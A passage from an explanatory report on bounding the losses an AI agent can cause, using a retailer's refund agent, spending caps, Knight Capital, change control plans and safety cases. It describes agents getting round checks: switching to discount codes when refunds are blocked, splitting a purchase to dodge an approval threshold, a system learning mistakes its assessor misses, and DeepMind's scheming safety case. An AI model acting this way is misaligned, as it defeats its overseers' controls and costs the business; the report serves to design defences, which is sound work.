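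Alshiekh and colleagues warn that a learner punished for unsafe choices during training may still make them after training, so the shield has to stay on.

### Payments already in progress

A cap of $10,000 does not always limit the loss to $10,000. Suppose the retailer's code adds up completed refunds and starts no new ones once the total reaches the cap. Payments take time to complete, and up to 50 can be in progress at once. Just before the total reaches $10,000, there could be 50 refunds of $200 on their way, and all of them will still go through. The bound is therefore

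$10,000 + 50 × $200 = $20,000 a day.

The payments in progress have the same effect as the car's speed. Stopping earlier by the same margin would not help here, because the margin is $10,000 and the code would have to stop at zero.

A better solution is to count each refund when it starts. The code then allows a new refund only if

completed + in progress + new ≤ $10,000,

and subtracts the amount again if a payment fails. This brings the bound back to $10,000. *APEX* (2026), a system for controlling agents' payments, calculates daily spending from settled and consumed payments. That keeps abandoned requests out of the total, but a cap of this kind can overshoot if several requests pass the check before any of them settles.

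Checking the total and reserving the money must also happen as one step. If two copies of the agent both read a total of $9,800 and each pays $200, the total becomes $10,200. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) reproduced this fault with several sub-agents that shared a budget for model calls. They overspent in all 30 runs without proper coordination, but in none with any of three careful designs, including an ordinary counter that only one sub-agent could use at a time. Khan also collected 63 confirmed reports of agents exceeding their budgets. These show that the problem recurs in different software, but not how common it is, because Khan searched for overruns.

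Reserving money for refunds is easy because the amount is known in advance. The cost of a call to a language model depends on how much text the model produces. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, note that software can observe this only afterwards, so a cap based on recorded spending can stop the next call but not the one that exceeds it. Khan's software instead reserves a cautious estimate, typically four to six times the actual cost by default, which makes much of the budget temporarily unusable. This doesn't work for models whose providers charge for hidden reasoning, because the provider's limit on output doesn't cover that reasoning.

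### The same cap for thirty days

A daily cap starts again every midnight. If the retailer's code counts only completed payments and nobody notices a problem for 30 days, the bound is

30 × $20,000 = $600,000.

Counting payments when they start halves this to $300,000. A fraudster can also take $10,000 just before midnight and another $10,000 just after, unless the code applies the cap to any 24-hour period.

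A latched cap helps only if refunds reach the $10,000 daily limit. The code then stops refunds until a person has reviewed them, so a second $10,000 day can't follow without a review. But a fraudster who takes $1,500 a day on top of the $8,000 of ordinary refunds never reaches the cap, and after 30 days the retailer has lost $45,000 without an alarm. Adding a 30-day cap of $260,000 would lower the bound from $300,000 and still leave room for the $240,000 of ordinary refunds. The cap can't be much lower without blocking ordinary refunds, because the code can't tell them from fraudulent ones.

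Ye and Tan retell a story about four research agents, two of which got stuck asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and they ran up a bill of $47,000. A daily cap of $500 would have limited the bill to about $5,500, and a latched cap to about $500, apart from any overshoot.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its automated trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what happened and which limits were missing. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

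Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. One of the router's functions, Power Peg, originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting elsewhere in the software and didn't retest Power Peg.

In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a signal that had formerly switched on Power Peg. When orders with that signal reached the eighth server, they switched on Power Peg, which kept sending trades to the market without counting them. From 212 small customer orders, the router made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15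 billion it hadn't meant to sell.

The SEC's market access rule already required brokers to have controls against this kind of error.

| The rule required controls to prevent | What Knight lacked |
|---|---|
| Orders that would take the broker or a customer past a preset credit or capital threshold in total | A threshold for the whole firm that automatically stopped orders |
| Orders with the wrong price or size, and duplicate orders | Adequate checks at the router, such as comparing the orders that left it with those that entered |

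Knight had position limits for certain trading groups, but these ignored outstanding orders, much as the retailer's first cap ignored payments in progress. The account in which the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. The main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, displayed no limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened, but the router kept trading.

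The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. An automatic $2 million limit could have stopped the router within about a second, though orders already sent could still have been filled. A person who took one minute to react would have let through about $150 million. Knight lost 7% on its actual position, and the same percentage loss on a $2 million position would have been about $140,000.

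Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in Power Peg, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and staff did not act on them. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which was the SEC's first under the rule, according to an SEC press release (2013).

### Harm outside the measurement

Like the $400,000 limit, a cap on refunds doesn't limit leaked data. Ray uses payments and emails to compare two kinds of rule. Code can add up transfers exactly, but deciding whether an email contains personal data requires a judge that sometimes makes mistakes. A stricter judge misses fewer leaks but blocks more harmless emails. Better information can improve this trade-off, but changing how strict the judge is can't remove it.

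The retailer can still cap something that code can count. If the agent may open at most 2,500 customer records a day, it can't leak more than 2,500 new ones that day. This limits the number of customers affected, but not the harm to each of them. A leaked address could be harmless, or it could help a violent former partner find somebody.

A convenient measure can also stay within its limit while the harm increases. Suppose the retailer pauses the agent when more than 20 customers a day complain about its decisions. An agent that pays every claim, including fraudulent ones, will get hardly any complaints. Blocking can also make the measure less reliable, because an agent that can't pay a refund may try another form of payment, such as a discount code. Ray shows that records from an agent running without a gate may not predict how it will behave with one. The retailer therefore has to test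 the agent with the cap on and include every form of payment in the total.

### Caps that multiply

If the retailer runs 50 copies of the agent and gives each its own $10,000 cap, the caps allow a total of $500,000 a day. The agents' permissions already limit the total to $400,000, so the caps don't reduce the worst-case payout. As with sub-agents, one shared counter restores the bound, as long as every payment goes through it.

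No single retailer can limit the combined losses across companies. Suppose 1,000 retailers use the same model, each with a working daily cap of $10,000, and a fraudster finds a message that works on all of them. Together they could lose $10 million in a day without any retailer exceeding its cap. The model's supplier, or an insurer that covers many of these retailers, would need a limit on the combined loss, but no one keeps a running total of payments across all the retailers.

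### When stopping does harm

A fraudster who opens 50 tickets early in the morning and gets $200 from each uses up the day's cap. Honest customers then get no refunds until the next day, or for longer if the cap is latched. Someone could also do this just to hurt the retailer. A lower cap for each customer makes it harder, but a fraudster can open more accounts.

The fallback also needs enough capacity. If all 2,000 of a day's tickets went to staff, at five minutes each they would take 167 hours, a full day's work for about 21 people. A retailer with fewer staff would have to let customers wait, leaving valid claims unpaid, which is one of the losses it set out to prevent. In tests of APEX, spending limits reduced total spending by 27.3%, but only 52.8% of requests succeeded. The paper attributes the low success rate to requests being blocked, as intended, when they exceeded the budget.

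The engineers who built Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" as its first requirement, "do not interfere" as its second and "prevent collisions" as its third. The system must not take over during landing or aerial refuelling, for example, when a sudden climb could cause an accident. It must also stay inactive if a subsystem it depends on has failed. Pilots could switch it off, and one said that a single unnecessary takeover would probably make pilots do so. The engineers therefore delayed each takeover until an alert pilot would already have acted. The delay leaves less room for error but makes the system more likely to be on when a pilot needs it.

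Blocking commands can prevent a system from recovering. Suppose two power lines are overloaded and an agent can relieve only one at a time. A gate that allows only commands with a safe end state would reject the first command, because the other line would still be overloaded. *SiLR* (2026) identifies this deadlock in existing gates. It simulates each command and compares the violations on every part of the network before and after, so that an agent can repair an unsafe state in several steps. A gate designed for normal operation may therefore need a separate rule for recovery.

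### Holding, reversing and rolling back

A monitor can't stop a refund once it has left the retailer's account. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) observes that guardrails that check actions beforehand don't guarantee their effects in outside systems. One response is to delay the irreversible step.

Ray's example is a rule that every payment must eventually have a confirmation. A gate that has to decide immediately can't enforce this rule, just as a monitor can't enforce the rule that every customer eventually gets a reply. But software can enforce the payment rule by holding each payment until its confirmation arrives. The retailer's rule works the same way, by holding refunds on returns until the warehouse scan.

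The retailer could hold other refunds for 24 hours. If staff find a problem, they can cancel every refund still on hold, limiting the loss to refunds already released. However, honest customers would wait a day longer, and the hold wouldn't help against fraud that takes 30 days to discover, because it doesn't help staff detect fraud sooner.

The retailer can also choose actions that it can reverse. It can cancel store credit until the customer spends it, and it can delete a draft email before somebody sends it. But a bound on losses can subtract only those that the retailer is certain to recover. A fraudster may spend the credit within minutes, and the retailer can't undo the disclosure of an address to a stranger. It makes sense to give the agent more freedom with drafts and held payments, and to keep the tightest caps and human approval for the step that sends or releases them.

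Rolling software back to an earlier version prevents further harm only if that version is safe now. While Knight's router was flooding the market, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Orders with the reused signal then activated Power Peg on those servers too, and the losses grew. A rollback is a kind of fallback controller, so it needs testing before an emergency. If the retailer plans to return to last month's version of its agent, it has to test that version with today's tools, messages and stored notes, and check that refunds still go through the shared counter.

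## Keeping the assessment valid when the system or its task changes

Suppose the retailer replaces the refund agent's model with a more capable one but keeps the same tools and permissions. The agent can still pay at most $200 on each of 2,000 tickets a day, so the $400,000 daily limit still holds as long as the code enforcing it works. The scenario table and the test record don't apply to the new model, because both depend on how often the old model made mistakes.

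The new model could be more accurate and still cost the retailer more. Suppose it gets the amount wrong on 0.2% of tickets instead of 1%, which cuts that loss from $600 a day to $120. Its replies are also more accommodating and often suggest opening a second ticket, so duplicate refunds rise from 0.2% of tickets to 1%, which raises their daily cost from $320 to $1,600. With fraud still at $400, the total rises from $1,320 a day to $2,120.

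The 3,000 clean test tickets supported a failure limit of 0.1% for the old model only. If the new model handles 2,400 of them exactly as the old one did, the retailer can keep those results, and staff need to review only the other 600, which takes 20 hours instead of 100.

The enforcement code also needs retesting. If the old model always requested one refund at a time and the new one sends several requests at once, the change could trigger a double-payment fault that never mattered before.

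### Which changes break which bound

A new model is the simplest case, because the retailer's permissions stay the same. Other changes can also affect the firm limits.

| Change | Scenario estimate and test record | $400,000 permission limit | $10,000 daily cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Need new evidence | Stands if the code still works | Stands if the code still works |
| Notes kept between tickets | Need new evidence, and test results are no longer independent | Stands | Stands |
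| Store credit added to the refund tool | Omit a way to lose money | Fails unless the code limits credit | Fails unless the total includes credit |
| Customers in a new country | Say little about the new customers | Stands if code limits the number of tickets | Stands |
| Customers who use their own agents | Based on slower, less persistent customers | Stands if code limits the number of tickets | Stands |

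The table covers only money. Notes don't affect either payment limit, but they break the retailer's limit on leaks, because a note might carry one customer's address into another customer's ticket.

The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. Adding store credit might take the payment company one line of code, yet it can invalidate every bound in the table. In the 2026 update of its framework, IMDA added advice on managing changes because small changes can have outsized effects, especially in complex systems.

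### Approving changes in advance

Makers of AI medical devices want to improve their models after the devices go on sale. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally needs a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan, which asks the FDA to approve specific future changes along with the device.

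The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a reissue of a December 2024 edition with the same title. A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change. It also states how often to expect updates, whether software will install them automatically and whether every device will get the same ones.
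- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will manage its data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the results that a new version must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The 2024 edition includes an invented example of a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its manufacturer plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, while keeping the share of real emergencies it detects within a fixed margin of the original version's. If the retrained model passes the planned tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. But if the model turns out to predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer can't advertise that ability without a new application, because the plan contains no test for it.

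Comparing each version with the original reveals losses that build up over several updates. If each update were compared only with the version before it and allowed to detect 2 percentage points fewer emergencies, ten updates could lower the detection rate by 20 points without any of them failing.

The manufacturer also has to follow the planned method. In another FDA example, a company follows its plan in retraining software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. The company probably needs a new application, even though the FDA had approved the retraining. Changing the plan generally requires one too. The guidance is not binding, but departing from an approved plan can make a device illegal to sell. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the 2025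 edition of the guidance has a flowchart to help manufacturers decide when a change still needs a new application.

The FDA will consider plans in which software retrains and updates itself, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far such updates can go. When MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported on the plans, an FDA official said the agency had approved several kinds of plan but had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device.

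### An update to a lung-disease test

Fibresolve is software that analyses chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. The FDA approved the original version along with a plan for changing it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested an update that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the software uses the original version.

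The plan required the new version to meet the original's performance targets and to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the original at detecting the disease or ruling it out. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients.

| | Original version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Detected, of 83 patients with the disease | 34 | 37 |
| Wrongly flagged, of 217 patients without it | 29 | 26 |

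The differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that the update is better, but the update is unlikely to be much worse. The 95% confidence intervals excluded falls of more than 1.2 points in detecting the disease and 0.5 points in ruling it out, both well inside the 10-point margin.

Using the same patients makes the comparison fairer, because neither version gets easier cases. However, the patients' records date from 2005 to 2018, so the result is weaker evidence about people having scans now. Reusing one set of patients also becomes riskier with each update. If a company tested 20 versions on them and released the one that scored best, part of that score would be luck. Some of the researchers work for Fibresolve's maker, which has an interest in the result.

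The retailer could write a similar plan for its own agent. The permitted change might be a newer model from the same supplier, with no new tools. Before using it fully, the retailer would run it on 3,000 tickets set aside for testing, submit a $201 refund to check the code, and limit refunds to $20 for the first week. The retailer would also specify in the plan which audit result triggers a return to the old model.

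### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many medical devices. The provider must show that such a system meets the Act's requirements through a conformity assessment, and must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change to a system already on the market that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

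The Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning in use. A change to such a system doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documents for the original assessment.

The cost of repeating an assessment often leads manufacturers to sell devices whose models never change, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. The reform would bring change plans into the EU's medical-device law too. But a plan can cover only changes that the manufacturer can foresee when applying, and the makers of the most innovative devices often can't foresee them.

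Companies also don't always know about the changes they need to plan for. In *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, Khan and Saeed (2026) point out that when a medical product relies on another company's general-purpose model, that company can retrain the model and change how the product behaves. Their proposed compliance framework therefore covers how the companies should divide responsibility for monitoring and controlling such changes. The retailer has the same problem if its supplier updates a model without changing the name. A contract could require the supplier to give notice or to keep the tested version available for a fixed period.

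### Conditional certificates

Another approach comes from research on self-adaptive systems, which alter their own settings or connections while running. Engineers state the conditions under which a guarantee holds, instead of approving particular changes, and software checks those conditions during operation. Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp, of Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, developed a version called conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts.

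A certificate contains one or more guarantees about a component. Each guarantee may depend on guarantees from other components (D) and on facts that software can observe at the time (E):

if D and E hold, then G holds.

Suppose a hay baler controls the speed of the tractor pulling it, and the two machines come from different makers. The baler's maker can guarantee that the pair will stop safely, but only if the tractor's maker guarantees a certain braking time and the speed sensor is working. When a farmer connects the machines, software compares their certificates and switches on automatic control only if the conditions match, so nobody has to assess that particular combination beforehand. If the sensor later fails, the guarantee lapses and the driver takes over.

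A certificate can also contain weaker guarantees for worse conditions. The refund agent's might look like this:

| Guarantee | Conditions | Refund limit while it applies |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.1% of tickets end in a wrong refund | The model and tools are the tested versions, the agent keeps no notes, and at most 1% of tickets are in Spanish | $200 |
| Refunds total at most $40,000 a day | The payment code passes its daily test, and there are at most 2,000 tickets | $20 |

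If the retailer starts selling in Mexico and half its tickets are now in Spanish, the 0.1% guarantee no longer applies. Software then automatically lowers the refund limit to $20, and larger refunds go to staff until the retailer has tested the agent in Spanish.

If the software checks the conditions only once an hour, the agent could handle about 80 tickets after a change has invalidated the guarantee. Checking before every ticket would avoid this.

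Some conditions are harder to monitor because they aren't observable. For example, no sensor can detect that customers have become better at lying. The retailer can easily check the model's name, but the name may stay the same when the model changes. The retailer could also run 50 standard tickets every morning and compare the results with earlier ones, though this would reveal only changes that affect those tickets.

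People also have to write the list of conditions, and they might leave something out. An omission is less likely for the $40,000 guarantee, which depends on a short piece of code and a count of tickets. The 0.1% guarantee depends on everything that could affect the model's mistakes, and two of its conditions are there only because the retailer thought of notes and Spanish.

### Assessing a plan before it runs

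An organisation can also leave part of the assessment until the agent proposes an action. Fixed rules can check amounts and recipients, another model can check free text, and a person can consider circumstances that neither covers. IMDA recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before irreversible or high-stakes actions, because constant supervision of every agent is impractical.

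An organisation could use the same checks to approve an agent's plans rather than the agent itself, as Reid and colleagues suggest. They leave open how this would work in practice.

The purchasing agent shows why the idea is attractive. Nobody can list everything it might do in a year, but one of its plans might have only five steps:

1. Get prices for 200 kettles from three approved suppliers.
2. Compare them using a service from a public registry.
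3. Choose the cheapest supplier that can deliver within two weeks.
4. Order up to $5,000 of kettles.
5. Record the order.

A reviewer can check what each step could do and notice, for example, that the comparison service would receive the retailer's prices. The agent can run the plan once the reviewer approves it or replaces that step.

Approving a plan does little good if the agent then departs from it. Reid and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning may not match the strategy it acts on. The harness therefore has to compare every tool call with the approved plan and block any that don't fit. It also has to reject vague plans, since one like "buy some good kettles" would permit almost anything.

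Strict plans make it harder for the agent to respond to what it finds. If all three suppliers have run out of kettles, the agent has to submit a new plan. CaMeL completed no AgentDyn tasks, which shows how badly an agent can do when its plan is fixed before it reads anything. Sending revised plans back for approval would avoid that failure but would give reviewers more work.

Approval also takes time. A purchasing agent might submit ten plans a day, which one person could read carefully. At one minute per plan, approving every plan for the refund agent's 2,000 tickets would take 33 hours of staff time a day. The retailer would have to use rules or another model to approve most of these plans and have staff review the rest.

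### When the assessor makes the same mistakes

A second model reduces risk only to the extent that it catches the errors the agent actually makes. The chance that a harmful action gets through is

P(agent errs) × P(assessor misses it, given that the agent erred).

Suppose the agent proposes a wrong refund on 1% of tickets, or 20 a day. Staff test the assessing model on errors they invented, and it misses 10% of them. The retailer might then expect two wrong refunds a day to get through. But if the two models are similar and tend to fail on the same false stories, the assessor might miss 70% of the agent's own errors, and 14 wrong refunds a day would get through.

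Reid and colleagues add that an assessing model may be sycophantic, tending to agree with the system it assesses. Training can make this worse, because if developers reward the system whenever the assessor approves its work, the system can learn to produce the mistakes that the assessor overlooks.

In the 2025 experiment by Tang and colleagues, even the best combination of agent and checking model left about a fifth of the dangerous cases unsafe. The share would be lower in ordinary work, but a fraudster also chooses which situations the agent meets.

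Giving the assessor different information from the agent can help more than giving it a different name or instructions. A model that reads only the customer's message can be misled by the same false claim as the agent. Code that checks the courier's delivery record uses evidence the customer didn't write.

### Approving by habit

People who approve many requests tend to stop examining them. Reid and colleagues write that reviewers may come to trust automated output too much (automation bias), tire of repeated decisions until they approve by reflex, or gradually lose the skills they need to spot an error. This can go on for months before a harmful request arrives and somebody approves it.

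The approval rate is a poor measure of whether reviewers have stopped checking requests. If 10 of every 1,000 requests are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them, only one percentage point less than a reviewer who approves everything. IMDA suggests monitoring how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take to respond. Response times are more useful here, because a reviewer who approves a request in two seconds can't have read the order and the complaint.

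Neither measure shows how much harm reviewers miss. Reid and colleagues recommend estimating this by planting known errors, which the retailer can do in testing. Suppose it plants 50 wrong refunds over a month, with the payments blocked, and its reviewers approve 20. The observed miss rate is 40%, and the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 53%. If the agent proposes 20 wrong refunds a day and a person reviews all of them, up to about 11 a day could get through on average. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, and that reviewers don't pay more attention because they know about the test.

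Reid and colleagues also describe a test in which one group of reviewers decides past requests with plenty of time. The retailer compares the results with decisions made at normal speed to see how many more errors reviewers miss because of their workload.

The remedy is usually to send people fewer approval requests. Progent, for example, requires approval for a policy change unless the change only reduces the agent's permissions. Suppose the retailer has a person approve only refunds above $100. Reviewing 150 of these a day, at two minutes each, takes five hours. If a holiday sale triples the number of refunds to review, one reviewer can no longer keep up without rushing. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload in advance, then adding reviewers or slowing the agent when requests exceed it. They also suggest leaving some decisions entirely to people, so that reviewers keep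 the skills they need to judge the agent's work.

### Harmless steps, harmful plans

An assessor who judges one step at a time can approve a harmful sequence without making a mistake on any step. Suppose the rule is to allow any step with at most a 1% chance of causing a loss. If an agent takes 20 such steps and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one loss can be as high as

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

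Steps that are harmless separately can also cause harm in combination. Suppose an agent exports the retailer's most expensive recent orders to look for delivery problems, copies the addresses into a separate file, sends that file to a mapping service to plan routes, and deletes the export to save space. Each step has an ordinary explanation, but together they give an outside company a list of homes with expensive new goods and remove the record of where the list came from.

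Approving the whole plan makes such a combination easier to see, but harm can also build up across several plans. If purchases above $5,000 need a manager's approval, the purchasing agent could split a $12,000 purchase into three $4,000 orders, each in a separate plan. The assessor needs a running total for each supplier, just as the refund code needs a daily one.

When several agents share the work, the whole sequence of events may not appear in any single log. Reid and colleagues recommend periodically giving reviewers a completed piece of work and asking them to reconstruct what happened, why, and where somebody could have stopped it. If the retailer's reviewers can't explain how the address list reached the mapping service even with all the logs and plenty of time, they are unlikely to stop a similar transfer while it is happening.

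## Combining the bounds in one argument for approval

The retailer has a cap on refunds, limits on what its agent can read and send, and a record of test results. Whoever approves the agent has to decide whether these are enough when combined. A safety case gives the reasons for such a decision. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Britain's nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965, and makers of cars, aircraft and medical systems later adopted them.

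### Claims, evidence and defeaters

The writer of a safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones until there is evidence for each. Every step needs a reason why the evidence supports the claim, and that reason usually rests on assumptions. Suppose the claim is that no refund exceeds $200, and the evidence is that the payment code refused a request for $201. The evidence supports the claim because the code treats every request above $200 alike and every refund goes through it. If the agent can also pay refunds through an old staff login, the claim is false even though the test result is still true.

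Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that one published template for AI safety cases lacks this middle step. It connects the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks to evidence, with no argument between them.

A defeater is a reason that would make a step in the argument fail. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone whose makers claim that it can fly safely in the current wind. Unexpected turbulence higher up would make that claim fail. Defeaters undermine an argument, unlike the events in a fault tree, which contribute to a hazard. The old staff login does no harm just by existing, but it undermines the argument that the payment code limits refunds.

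Gohar and colleagues recommend recording where each defeater applies, what the engineers did about it, what risk remains and what should prompt a reassessment. They based this advice on 46 papers and applied it to two systems, but they have not yet studied whether it helps other engineers.

Looking for defeaters may not replace hazard analysis, as *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) notes, citing earlier work by Graydon. A team could examine every step of an argument about refunds without noticing that the argument leaves out data leaks.

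### The dispute over AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for the most capable AI models leave out too much of the engineering method they are named after. Developers and researchers mostly wait until a model exists, then argue that tests show it is safe to release. Traditional engineers begin the case when development starts and maintain it until the system goes out of service. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the argument. The retailer would start its case before choosing the agent's tools, when it can still easily leave one out.

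Some AI researchers doubt that safety cases are useful. Ryan Greenblatt argued in 2025 that they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Dillon Bowen and colleagues objected that a developer could stop testing as soon as it had one compelling case. Feakins and colleagues answer that these criticisms fit "paper safety", in which people write documents to confirm a decision they have already made. They argue that a proper case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout a system's life.

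Starting early is only a partial answer, because traditional industries produce paper safety too. An official inquiry criticised paper safety after a British Nimrod military aircraft that had a safety case was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Starting early gives engineers more chances to act on what they find, but it doesn't make them look for reasons they might be wrong.

Outside reviewers have more reason to look for flaws in a safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. DeepMind argued that a model secretly pursuing its own goals could cause severe harm only if it was both aware of its own situation and as stealthy as the most skilled humans. It used test results to argue that Gemini did not have both abilities.

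The reviewers looked for severe harm that had required no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. The update reached them through a privileged channel after ordinary checks failed. The reviewers also cite Knight Capital, but this example is weaker because the company lost about $460 million, less than the $1 billion they used to define severe harm. The CrowdStrike case alone casts doubt on DeepMind's first step, and better test results for Gemini would not remove that doubt.

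The reviewers judged the tests to be moderate evidence about how Gemini performs on such tasks, but weak evidence about its abilities in actual use. They recommend that developers name the weakest parts of their cases, and that reviewers form their own view before reading the developer's. The review took six people about four person-months in total, which may be hard to fit into a commercial release schedule.

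### A safety case for the refund agent

The retailer's main claim might be that the agent can handle up to 2,000 tickets a day for the next three months, because the losses it causes will stay within limits the retailer has accepted. A smaller claim covers each of the three losses the retailer has named.

| Claim | Support | Main assumptions | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds total at most $10,000 a day | A cap in code that counts each payment when it starts | Every payment goes through one counter | The refund tool gains a store-credit option that the counter ignores |
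| No email contains a private detail that its recipient may not see | Permissions on orders, and code that tracks labelled data | Every private detail has the right label, and email is the only way out | A delivery note contains an unlabelled address |
| The agent wrongly refuses at most 1% of valid claims | Tests on 3,000 valid claims, and a list of likely causes | Live claims resemble the tests, and staff notice every wrong refusal | Many customers start writing in Spanish |

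The claim about money is the best supported, because it holds whatever the model does. The retailer can remove the store-credit defeater by making the code reject any form of payment it doesn't recognise.

The claim about private details takes more work to support, because the code that fills in placeholders keeps only labelled details out of the wrong emails. An unlabelled address in a delivery note could still get through, so the retailer has to keep such notes away from the model or treat the whole note as private. The claim also doesn't cover what a reader could infer from the wording of a reply.

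The claim about refusals has the weakest support, because code can't tell whether a customer's claim is valid. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 12 of the 3,000 valid claims in the test. The upper limit on its error rate, at 95% confidence, is about 0.65%, or 13 customers a day if every ticket contains a valid claim. That is within the 1% limit, but the result applies only to claims like those in the test. The retailer's list of likely causes of wrong refusals, such as a misread returns policy, helps staff choose varied test claims, but it can't show that they have covered every cause.

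The average can also hide unequal treatment. If six of the 12 wrong refusals were among 100 claims written in poor English, the agent wrongly refused 6% of those claims and 0.2% of the rest.

The claims in the argument can also conflict. Once fraudsters have used up the day's cap, valid requests for payment go unpaid. Tests that staff ran without the cap would not show this, and the evidence for each claim might still look sound on its own.

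Once the retailer has named the weakest claim in its argument, it could redesign the agent to pay refunds but leave refusals to staff. Code can enforce this rule and pass stalled tickets to staff after a deadline. Valid refund requests could then go unpaid only through a staff mistake or a delay. If the agent would otherwise refuse 150 tickets a day, reviewing them at five minutes each would take 12.5 hours of staff time a day.

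In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of analysis on a safety case they wrote for an invented robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its product code. Justifying their understanding of the case led them to revise the system and the decision as well as the argument.

They also propose testing whether the person who approves a system can explain the case, predict the effect of a change and challenge the reasoning. The retailer could ask its manager what would happen to the money claim if the refund tool could also issue store credit. A manager who can't answer shouldn't approve the agent, even if the document looks good. The researchers have devised such tests but haven't yet tried them on decision-makers.

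### The lists inside the constraints

One objection is that limits on actions and outcomes depend on lists too:

1. A constraint is designed around losses that somebody has named.
2. To calculate the worst permitted outcome, an assessor needs a list of what each tool can do.
3. A cap covers only the quantities that somebody chose to measure.
4. Enforcement works only if somebody has found and closed every route around it.
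5. Nobody can be sure that these lists are complete.

So a constraint, like a list of scenarios, can fail because somebody left something out. All four kinds of omission appear in the example of the retailer's agent: unfair refusals that nobody named as a loss, a new store-credit option, a complaint count that stays low while fraud rises, and an old staff login.

The objection is right that constraints need lists, but these lists are much shorter than a list of behaviours. The retailer might list three losses, four tools, two forms of payment and seven accounts that can move money, for a total of 16 entries, compared with 1.5 trillion possible sequences of tool calls.

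They are also more stable, because customers can change what they write at any time, while a tool or an account usually changes only when somebody changes the system. The retailer can require a review before its own staff make such a change, and its code can reject unfamiliar options if a supplier makes the change.

Lists of payment routes are also easier to check. If the bank reports that $9,400 left the refund account but the counter recorded only $9,000, $400 left by a route missing from the list. The check finds the route only after the payment, but nobody has to guess what the agent might do.

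Two people can also make separate lists and compare them, much as the reviewers of DeepMind's case recommend for risk pathways. Suppose an engineer finds six routes to the retailer's money and a reviewer finds five, with four in common. They have found seven between them. If they worked independently and every route was equally easy to find, the estimated total is

6 × 5 / 4 = 7.5,

so they may have missed one. Obscure routes are harder for both people to find, so the true number is probably higher.

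The effect of an omission also depends on the list. The retailer can use allow-lists for tools and payment options, so that the code blocks anything missing from them, and it can close most routes by giving the password only to the payment code. It can't block unlisted losses in the same way, so if nobody has named unfair refusals as a loss, nothing stops them by default.

The reply therefore holds best when an agent has a few narrow tools, code can count the losses it could cause, and the organisation controls its routes to the outside world. It is much weaker for an agent with an unrestricted shell or browser, because listing everything such a tool can do is nearly as hard as listing every behaviour. It fails when an agent can connect to new services faster than anyone can assess them, or when the loss depends on how a reader understands a piece of text.

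For a general-purpose model, even the list of losses may be long. DeepMind's framework covers misuse, AI research and development, and misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The reviewers note that these categories leave out combinations, such as a person misusing a misaligned model.

### When failure probabilities can be multiplied

If a list might be incomplete, an organisation can add another layer of protection. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* argues that no single layer, however well designed, can make language-model agents safe. The paper cites attacks that succeeded more than 84% of the time on the Agent Security Bench, but says such results are consistent with its argument and don't prove it.

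Suppose the retailer's own cap fails on one day in 1,000, and it asks the payment company to enforce a second cap that fails equally often. The probability that both fail on the same day is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given that A failed).

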